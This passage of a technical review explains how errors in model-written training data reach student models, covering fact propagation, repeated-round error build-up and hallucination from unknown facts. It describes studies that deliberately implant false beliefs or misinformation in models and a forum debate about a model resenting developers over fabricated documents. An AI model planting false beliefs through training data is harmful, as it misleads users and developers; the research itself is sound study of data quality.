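Misinterpretation was the most common type of error, accounting for nine of the 18 errors among the paper's 20 printed examples. There were three errors of each other type. The remaining two examples were correct claims that Gemini, the judge, had wrongly rejected. The examples aren't a random sample, so they can't give an error rate for the judge, but they are a reason to treat the precision figures as approximate.

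Because misinterpretation is a prominent error, prevention takes more than telling a rewriter not to add new facts. That instruction is aimed at cases like Mr. Doe and does little when the model misreads a note. A reward for faithful rephrasing would need to penalise distorted claims as well as added ones.

Twenty-five notes is a small sample, and the rewriters were small models. Stronger models might well make fewer mistakes, and hospital shorthand is harder to read than most of the responses in an alignment dataset. The study's most general lesson may come from the classifiers that the researchers trained on the original and the rewritten notes. Classifiers using the rewritten notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as those using the originals, but they did worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which requires fine detail. The score for that task (micro F1, where 1 is perfect)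 fell from 0.56 with the original notes to 0.46 when Llama rewrote whole notes, but only to 0.54 when it worked in chunks. A developer who had tested only the predictions of death and readmission would have concluded that rewriting did no harm.

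## How do false statements in the data reach the student, and do they build up?

Supervised fine-tuning makes a false sentence more probable in the same way as a true one. Suppose developers train a student on the false claim that Intel made the Commodore 64's processor. At the maker's name, the student scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the score of "Intel" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If the student gave the correct name, "MOS", 70% and "Intel" 5%, the score of "MOS" receives about three-quarters of the total reduction.

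Data that contain both versions pull the student both ways. If the false answer follows a prompt F times and the true answer follows it T times, the training loss is lowest when the student gives the false answer a probability of

$$p_{\text{false}} = \frac{F}{F+T}$$

This ignores whatever the student learned in pre-training, which usually favours the true answer.

### Repetition, wording and prior knowledge

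An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, roughly fits the formula. Their training data stated the capital of each of 43 countries correctly 465 times. For 11 of the countries, they added 500 or 1,000 false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500, the formula gives the false capital a probability of 52%, and two small Qwen models each preferred it in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000, the formula gives 68%, and both models preferred the false capital every time. Across eight models with up to 48 billion parameters, 1,000 false statements led each model to prefer the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases on average.

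These are large amounts of false text. In the runs with the two small models, the 1,000 false statements per country made up about 35% of the training text. A developer's dataset is unlikely to repeat one mistake so often, although a generator that has a fact wrong may repeat the error whenever the subject comes up.

A student that prefers a false answer doesn't always act on it. Tian and Rizoiu also had each model answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight capitals from the answers. Compared with the same amount of true training, false training raised the rate at which the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell more, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers could lead the rule to a third city. Testing the fact with a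 direct question can therefore overstate how often the false answer carries over to later choices, and miss other errors that false training causes.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. The police had in fact taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 people over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, less than 2% of its training tokens, and then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of 36 answers, 15 included the claim that people were arrested for arson, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 included the number 183. Others had 13, 18 or 133.

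To find out which part of the posts mattered, they varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to that claim in seven of 12 responses when the number was 24, and in eight of 12 when it was 183. Passages about alleged offences and charges never did, with either number. So a student can learn a false relationship and attach a number that never appeared with it in training. A developer who searches the data for that number will not find the source of the error.

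A student model's prior knowledge offers only limited protection against false statements in the data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing outputs back to training examples, includes a test on Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably learned most of the relevant facts in pre-training. Its false answers still rose sharply after fine-tuning on data that included deliberately false answers.

The plausibility of the falsehood matters more. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, language models wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. For example, they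 trained a model on the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F, instead of 350°F, and then asked it to write code for a smart oven.

The models usually learned plausible falsehoods, applying them in practical tasks and defending them when a second model argued the opposite. They were less consistent with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Varied documents taught the false claims more effectively than paraphrases of a single description.

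This is worrying for model-written data because a generator's mistakes are usually plausible. A wrong release date or admission rule is much more likely to get into a dataset than a made-up law of gravity, and the student is also more likely to learn it.

### The university adviser

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* is a rare study that compares a student model's mistakes with its training data. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the data, which consisted of 2,676 conversations between students and an adviser on studying abroad. A program filled question templates with random countries, degrees and universities, so some questions were about courses that do not exist. Automatic checks found no formatting faults or duplicate conversations, but nothing checked the facts.

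The author fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 2,274 of the conversations and compared it with the original model on 50 questions from the remaining conversations. A Claude model graded the answers without being told which model had written them. It rated the original model's answer better on 23 questions and the fine-tuned model's better on nine. Its accuracy scores for the two models differed on 18 questions, and the original scored higher on 16 of them. The author checked the most sensitive of these against university, government and other official pages, and found four where the fine-tuned model's answer contained a confident error and the original's did not.

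For each error, the author then looked for training answers on the same topic and checked them against the same outside sources.

| Topic | The student's error | Error in a training answer | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health cover in Australia | International students qualify for Medicare after six months | They may qualify after more than 12 months | They generally don't qualify and must hold student health insurance |
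| Medical degrees | Steps for entering a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford | Entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford | Stanford has no undergraduate medical degree; Oxford's has another name |
| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must submit scores from the GRE, a general graduate test | Invented requirements for a master's in data science there | The school requires the MCAT, a medical test, and has no such master's |
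| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Named scholarships that don't appear to exist | Commonwealth Scholarships that include Brazil | Brazil is not in the Commonwealth |

The Medicare case is the most convincing. As with the bushfire posts, the student model learned a false relationship but changed the number. Here the relationship was that international students become eligible once they have lived in Australia long enough. The Harvard match is much looser, since the two errors share little beyond the school and an invented requirement.

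Loose matches are easy to find in data with this many mistakes. The error rates given earlier, 27.5% for clear errors (95% interval 16% to 43%) and 40% on a wider count (26% to 55%), come from a model in the same Claude family, which judged a sample of 40 of these answers. Nobody checked its verdict on each answer, so the true rate could lie outside both intervals. But if even a quarter of the answers were wrong, the training set would contain well over a thousand faulty answers, and a determined search could probably find one that loosely resembles almost any mistake about studying abroad.

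The author claims only that the data are sufficient to explain the errors. The study covers one training run, and fine-tuning might also have made the student more likely to guess, which can happen even when the new facts are true. A better test, which the author proposes but did not run, would compare the two models on questions whose nearest training answers are correct. If the fine-tuned model did worse there as well, copying could not be the whole explanation.

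The fine-tuned model's answers were closer to Gemini's reference answers than the original model's were, as measured by BERTScore, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Those references came from the same unchecked process as the training data, so a student could improve its score by learning Gemini's mistakes.

### How much false data does it take?

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) took about 11,000 examples and replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the answers with ones that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written to contradict the correct content. They then fine-tuned 12 small instruction-following models on these examples. Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 42% and 97% of the test questions correctly. At high levels of contamination, average accuracy was only about 25%, and about 70% of responses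 followed the contradictory pattern, though their grammar remained perfect.

The test questions were new, so the models had learned a general habit of contradicting the facts, whether or not they had also learned particular falsehoods. Larger models learned the habit more readily. Ordinary hallucinations are less regular, so they should be harder to learn as a habit. The lowest share of false examples tested was also 25%, while audits of model-written data often find errors in 7% to 20% of examples.

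*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) covers a lower range. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice, and the results approached those of the original model only when at least 90% of the data were correct. Even 10% incorrect data increased harmful output, including on topics the false advice did not cover. In the bushfire study, by contrast, 25 false passages produced the arson claim in six of 12 answers, and 100 passages produced it in five of 12 in the matching run. Tian and Rizoiu rightly say that this single comparison can't establish how the effect depends on the number of false passages. These experiments show no common threshold, and there is little reason to expect one when they differ so much in what they count as false data.

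Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, studied models trained to read a text and list the facts in it, such as a person's date of birth. They counted a fact as hallucinated if it appeared in the text but not in the list the model was trained to give, so a hallucinated fact could be true.

| Comparison | Recall with fewer hallucinations | Recall with more |
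|---|---|---|
| Documents, with many facts missing from the lists | 68.8% | 29.6% |
| Sentences, with 28% of facts deleted from the lists | 93.0% | 73.9% |
| Sentences, with irrelevant facts added to the text by Llama 2 | 93.0% | 91.0% |

Recall (here, the share of a text's facts that the model lists) fell by 39.2 and 19.1 percentage points in the first two comparisons. Precision fell by less than two points for sentences and rose for documents. The models learned to leave facts out because their training examples did. The document comparison used two existing sets of annotations, so other differences between them may explain part of the larger drop.

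Neither of the large drops in the study came from false sentences, although the study is sometimes useful as evidence that hallucinations damage a student. It shows that a student learns the relationship between a prompt and its response. A summariser trained on summaries with unsupported additions could learn to make such additions itself, even if every addition in its training data happened to be true. Llama 2's irrelevant additions did little harm because nothing prompted the models to list that kind of fact anyway.

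### Errors about the model itself

Some sentences that are true when the generator writes them become false when the student repeats them. For example, "I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI" is true when ChatGPT says it, but false when another company's model copies it. Checking the sentence against an encyclopaedia won't catch this error, because whether the sentence is true depends on which model the developer is about to train.

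Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. In one well-known case, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to tell users that OpenAI had developed it. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and attributed the mistake to public datasets that several developers use.

Li and colleagues also blame hallucination for models misidentifying themselves. They found that the confused models produced quite different outputs from the models they claimed to be, and concluded that nobody had copied or rebranded one as the other. The different outputs are evidence against rebranding, but much weaker evidence against training on another model's answers, since a few conversations containing "I am ChatGPT" could teach a student the wrong name without making the rest of its writing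 sound like ChatGPT.

Model-written data can also pass on traits that no developer asked for. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier could tell two models' responses apart 96.5% of the time. After both models were fine-tuned on the same synthetic dataset, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three detectors attributed text from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, almost entirely to Claude. US agencies have reported that Kimi K3's developer trained it on Claude data, and Anthropic has reported that GLM-5.3's developer extracted data from Claude shortly before the release. A shared writing style makes it more plausible that a model could also learn to give the wrong name from such data, but doesn't prove that it will.

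Developers can reduce the number of false statements that reach the student. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that some models identify themselves as GPT or Claude when given misleading prompts, and links this to training on GPT or Claude outputs. Phi-4, which Microsoft deliberately trained on a great deal of GPT output, did not have the worst score. The researchers infer that its developers had cleaned up the data about the model's identity.

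Newer models have improved, at least when the prompt isn't designed to mislead them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in all but six of 320 trials. *STEMMA* (2026) used misleading prompts and found failure rates from 0% to 82%, depending on the model. A wrong name given in response to a misleading prompt is poor evidence about training data, because the model may be going along with a suggestion in the prompt.

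### Documents written to shape a model's values

Developers also create false or fictional statements about AI on purpose. In alignment pretraining, they add stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, written by language models, to the pre-training data. They hope the student will imitate these systems. Many of the documents describe events that never happened, so a fact-checker would reject them, but removing them would also remove the examples the student is meant to learn from.

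*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post that its author calls speculative, argues that the method could do harm in more capable models. Nothing else in the training data refers to the invented events, so a capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated and store them differently from real ones. Later training gives the model a personality, which has to fit with what the model has learned about its own training. The author fears that the model might settle on a familiar character from fiction, the child who turns against its parents after discovering that they lied about the world. The post instead recommends honest training data, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out principles without trying to change the model's beliefs about the world.

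The first reply objects that there is no empirical evidence for this, and that ordinary later training seems more likely to cause resentment in a model that hasn't had a good start. It adds that developers could avoid deceiving the model by labelling the documents as synthetic stories and explaining their purpose. The post's author agrees with the labelling.

The two disagree more about the research. The reply cites Slocum and colleagues, who found that the apparent reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to whether a model absorbed its claims. The author answers that the same study found implanted claims to be fragile, and distinguishable inside the model, when they contradicted basic knowledge. Stories about AI might be similarly fragile and distinguishable in a larger model with a more detailed picture of the world. By the author's figures, alignment pretraining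 also used about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, roughly 550 times as many as the 20 million in Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning.

Another reply is about timing. To resent the documents, a model would have to recognise them during pre-training, when it has little awareness of its own situation, or remember them in detail much later. By then it would probably have seen many other kinds of synthetic text, such as maths exercises, and would have no obvious reason to single out these documents. The author answers that these documents, unlike maths exercises, are meant to change the model's beliefs about the world.

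Slocum and colleagues' results seem to favour the replies for today's models. A story about a helpful AI system is much closer to the conceivable falsehoods that models absorbed well in their tests than to a new law of gravity. But the tests measured whether models accepted implanted claims, not whether they distrusted the people who had implanted them. Labels may also have less effect than both sides assume. In a forum discussion of *Negation neglect*, a paper on models that fail to learn negations, one commenter wonders whether a model that memorised a novel in which Ed Sheeran wins an Olympic medal would later report the medal as fact. If labels are that weak, developers lose little by adding them but can't rely on them to keep fiction separate from fact.

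### What happens over repeated rounds

A student can generate the training data for the next student, and its mistakes then enter the new dataset. Research on repeated training has mostly studied a related problem called model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the rare parts of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024).

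Sampling alone can remove rare topics from the data. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a generator that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn about the disease, and neither can a model trained only on its output. Adding real data can bring the disease back. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2023) found that when image generators are trained on generated images over repeated rounds, their quality or diversity declines unless each round includes enough fresh real data.

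Losing a rare fact isn't the same as stating a false one, though a generator with more gaps in its knowledge may well fill more of them with guesses. A simple formula shows how false statements themselves could build up. Let e be the share of false claims in one round's data. Then

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-f)(c\,e + n)$$

Here c is the share of existing errors that the student passes on, n is the share of new errors it adds, and f is the share of all errors that a filter catches and corrects before the next round. The values below are illustrative and assume that n is 3% and c is 90% in each round, and that the first generator was trained on error-free data.

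| Filter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Catches 80% of all errors | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Catches 80% of new errors, 20% of inherited ones | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Without a filter, errors level off at n/(1 − c), or 30%, when the old errors that drop out in each round balance the new ones. The two filters perform the same after one round because there are no inherited errors yet. In the long run, the filter that is bad at recognising inherited errors leaves about three times as many errors as the other.

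The unequal filter is probably more realistic when a model checks its own data. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to screen answers before training on them. The model is told to check whether the claims "align with established knowledge" and to lean towards acceptance when it is unsure. A student that has already learned that international students qualify for Medicare is unlikely to reject the same claim when it sees it again. When Slocum and colleagues asked their models to criticise texts containing the implanted claims, the models usually missed all but the least plausible falsehoods. A filter that checks claims against outside sources doesn't share this weakness.

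Keeping human data in each round has the same effect in the formula as a filter. If a share r of each round's data comes from people and contains no errors, r replaces f. Without any other check, 10% human data would lower the long-run error share from 30% to about 14%, and 50% would lower it to 2.7%. Human data also contain errors, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

The results depend heavily on c, which nobody has measured for ordinary datasets. If students passed on only half of the existing errors, the unfiltered share would level off at 6%, and if they passed on 95%, it would reach 60%. Repeated and plausible errors probably have a high c, while an error that appears once may disappear in the next round. The formula also counts new errors in claims that are already false. If new errors could occur only in correct claims, the limit in the table would be 23% instead of 30%.

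Further training doesn't necessarily remove an error. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on text that left out the affected countries, it began its answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the correct capitals worked much better on direct questions. In an experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, a model corrected this way preferred the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But its accuracy in the card game was only 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from chance, while models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the true statements had stayed in the data alongside the false ones, the corrected models scored 82.7%.

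## Why can training on facts the student does not know make it less accurate?

Fine-tuning on model-written data can make a student less accurate even if a developer has removed every false sentence from the dataset. If the data correctly gives the Commodore 64's price but the student never learned it, fine-tuning teaches the student to state an exact price that it can't recall. The student may later state an exact price for a computer whose price it has never seen, and get it wrong.

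Several researchers had suggested by 2023 that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know could make it less accurate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first needed a way to tell whether the model already knew the fact in each training example.

### Sorting facts by what the student knows

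Their procedure, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), asks the pre-trained model each question many times. Pre-trained models don't reliably answer questions, so each prompt opens with four example questions of the same type and their answers, such as "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". The researchers used ten random sets of examples for each question. With each set, they collected one greedy answer, for which the model always outputs its most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, which sometimes include less probable tokens. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

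| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
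| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from the Wikidata database. "Unknown" only means that the model failed in all 170 attempts, but the label seems accurate, because after fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

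### Unknown facts do their damage late

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They tested each model on questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so it had to rely on what it learned in pre-training.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. By 50 epochs, the model had learned all the examples, and test accuracy had fallen. When half the examples were Unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

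A dataset with more Unknown examples also has fewer known ones, which could explain the lower accuracy. The researchers therefore removed the Unknown examples and trained again. At the peak this made almost no difference. At 50 epochs the models without Unknown examples did better, and their lead grew with the share of Unknown examples that the researchers had removed. Unknown facts were therefore roughly neutral until the model learned them. A regression over all the runs puts numbers on this:

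$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two N's count the known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage also spread to types of question that the training data didn't contain. Training the model on the locations of places it didn't know could make it worse at naming company founders. When all the training facts were Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the model had answered correctly in every greedy trial before fine-tuning, fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

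Training on facts the student knows less securely can work better than training only on those it knows best. Peak accuracy was 43.6% with MaybeKnown examples and 40.5% with HighlyKnown examples. Most of the gain was on MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. Training can evidently make half-remembered facts easier to recall, so a developer who filters too strictly loses that benefit.

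Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, though Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when a dataset mixes many tasks with different best stopping points. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that three epochs of fine-tuning were enough to do serious harm. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about the invented people. In runs where every fine-tuning question about one attribute concerned people the model had never seen, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for the people it had been taught about.

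The damage was much smaller when the training data also included some known facts about the same attribute. A low overall share of unfamiliar facts can therefore be misleading. If the student knows 95% of the facts in a dataset but none of the computer prices, it may still get worse at prices.

Both experiments used short factual questions, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. However, they cite a result on longer text that is consistent with theirs, where a model trained on answers written with the help of retrieved documents was less factual than one trained on answers written without them.

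### How a model responds when it has nothing to recall

A model that has learned nothing about a subject still has to output something when a user asks about it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that it falls back on the kind of response that accompanied unfamiliar examples in its training data. With a familiar example, fine-tuning can build on a link between question and answer that already exists. With an unfamiliar one there is no such link, and the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to find one guess that does reasonably well on all of them:

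$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

P is a probability distribution over responses that does not depend on the question, s_i is the target response for example i, and 𝓛 is the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the P with the lowest loss on the unfamiliar examples is the distribution of their target responses.

Kang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B separately on two multiple-choice datasets. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one dataset and were always B or C in the other. The two resulting models behaved alike on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four options and the second's towards half B and half C.

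They then used short trivia questions and varied which training questions had "I don't know" as the answer. When the unfamiliar questions had this answer, the model gave it more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model gave that answer at about the same rate whether or not it knew the correct one. A dataset can therefore contain many "I don't know" answers without teaching the student when to use them.

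Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their half-Unknown dataset. When its accuracy peaked, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Relabelling reduced the share of all test questions answered correctly from 43% to 36%, and the share answered wrongly from 57% to 22%. Training past the peak no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

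*Stick to What You Know* includes a similar comparison on realistic instruction data, this time written by humans. The researchers tested which claims in Open Assistant responses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could recall. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. Each set also had 1,777 ordinary responses, but the share of known claims in those responses varied between sets. The models trained on these sets each wrote biographies of 500 people.

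| Known claims in the training responses | Refusals | Share of claims supported | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Kang and colleagues' account could explain the refusals. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but the ordinary responses stayed within what the model could recall only in the first dataset, so the first model saw only refusals in response to unfamiliar material. The other two models also saw confident answers beyond their knowledge. The drawback is that the first model produced far fewer true claims overall. The second and third models are nearly equal in accuracy, so the harm here doesn't follow the linear relationship in Gekhman and colleagues' regression. The training responses also differed somewhat in length, which may have affected the results.

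### The same problem in reward models

In reinforcement learning, what a model learns to do when it does not know the answer depends on how the developer scores each response. Kang and colleagues gave a model two points for a correct multiple-choice answer and subtracted three for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3, or −1.75 points on average. When saying "I don't know" also lost three points, guessing was the better choice, and the model learned to guess. The model learned to say "I don't know" when that response scored zero.

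A reward model, which scores answers when people can't check them all, can also guess when it scores unfamiliar responses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a response was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct responses, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar responses in general, including false ones.

This can easily happen when a stronger generator writes the data. The researchers trained a reward model built on Llama 2 7B on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5. They scored each text with FActScore, adding two points for every true fact and subtracting three for every false one. GPT-3.5 could write true things that Llama 2 had never learned, so the reward model was trained on high scores for claims it could not check. It later greatly overestimated the quality of responses on unfamiliar subjects.

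The researchers trained a second reward model on texts written by Llama 2 7B itself. When Llama 2 wrote about something it didn't know, it mostly got the facts wrong, so unfamiliar claims in this training data had low scores. The researchers call this second model a conservative reward model. They used both reward models to train Llama 2 to write more accurately.

| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
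|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With the reward model trained on GPT-3.5 texts | 53% | 54% |
| With the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so the improvement came from leaving out false ones. FActScore supplied the grades for training and also measured the final result, so the training could have exploited flaws in the metric. It is still striking that the weaker model's data was more useful.

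### Losing facts that the student used to know

Kang and colleagues explain what a model does with questions it could never answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, asked why a model also starts to fail on questions it used to get right. They use "hallucination" to mean these new failures, which they treat as forgetting.

They used SLiCK to choose 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions. The facts were about the locations of places, capital cities, and the language or country of origin of creative works. They held out a separate set of HighlyKnown facts from training to measure forgetting. Most experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

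In the first epoch or two, the model learned the format of the task, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed stable and finished at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, finished training 11 to 12 points less accurate with the unknown facts than without them. The losses were greater on MaybeKnown facts, which the models knew less securely, at 18 to 19 points for the larger models and about 21 for the small one.

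The results were different for WeaklyKnown facts. The small model could answer about 16% of these questions before fine-tuning. Training on the full mixture barely changed that, but training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced it to 4% or 5%. Like Gekhman and colleagues' result on MaybeKnown examples, this is a reason not to limit the data to the facts the student knows best.

### Three explanations for the forgetting

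Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible causes:

- A learned habit of answering. Every training example rewards the model for giving an answer, so it learns to answer whether or not it has anything to go on. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- Limited capacity. The model has room for only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones. The damage should depend on how many facts it learns.
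- Interference. The model represents similar things in similar ways, so learning about one changes its answers about the others. The damage should depend on how closely the new facts resemble the old.

To separate them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers varied the number of invented places from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

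Training on a million places with name-like identifiers lowered accuracy on real places that the model had known by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy never fell by more than about four points, even with a million places. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause, since a million new facts of either kind should need about the same capacity. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the drop came from the resemblance between the places rather than from the answers.

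The researchers also made partly random names. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representations of each kind of name resembled those of real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Made from pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| Same, with one piece randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
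| Same, with two pieces randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a look-up table in which the entries aren't fully separate. Each subject x has an internal representation k_x, and each possible answer y has a direction u_y. One training step on a new subject j with the answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

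$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure how far two directions overlap. The first pair determines which answers gain, and the second determines which old subjects feel the effect. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. Milan's correct answer is lost if enough of these small pushes add up to more than Italy's lead.

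In this theory, the risk to an old fact rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. That gives the right order for the four kinds of name in the table, but it explains less well why a million identifiers did so little harm. With a similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers give a total of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't give more than 10,000. Yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. The measured similarities may overstate the overlap that matters, since even unrelated words often have fairly similar representations in a language model. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts orderings.

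The evidence against a learned habit is weaker than the evidence against limited capacity. An identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee looks nothing like a place name, so a model could learn to guess when it sees one and still answer questions about real cities as before. Partly random names would be partly recognisable too. Measurements inside the model do favour interference. The representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% when the model learned identifiers, roughly the effect of learning the task format, and by 11% when it learned name-like places. A habit and interference can also both be at work, since Kang and colleagues tested questions the model could never answer, while these experiments tested facts it already knew.

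Dang and colleagues also found that after training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the name of the person in the question and so relied more on the surrounding words. When they restricted how far attention could change, accuracy fell less. The damage spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 6.7 on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Research summarised in *PRISM* (2026) similarly suggests that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can weaken the cues specific to a subject, so that the model gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has stored the right one. Dang and colleagues report that their key findings held on models of up to 32 billion parameters, four times the size of the largest model Kaplan and colleagues tested.

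### Two ways to prevent it

Kaplan and colleagues' first remedy, self-distillation, lets the student learn new facts but limits how far its other predictions move. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on the full mixture with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{KL}\big(p^{\tau}_{\text{frozen},j}\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\text{student},j}\big)$$

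averaged over the training examples. The first term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token differ from the frozen copy's at each of the n token positions. The temperature τ sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and λ sets how strongly the second term counts. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. The frozen copy has a similar job to the reference model in DPO.

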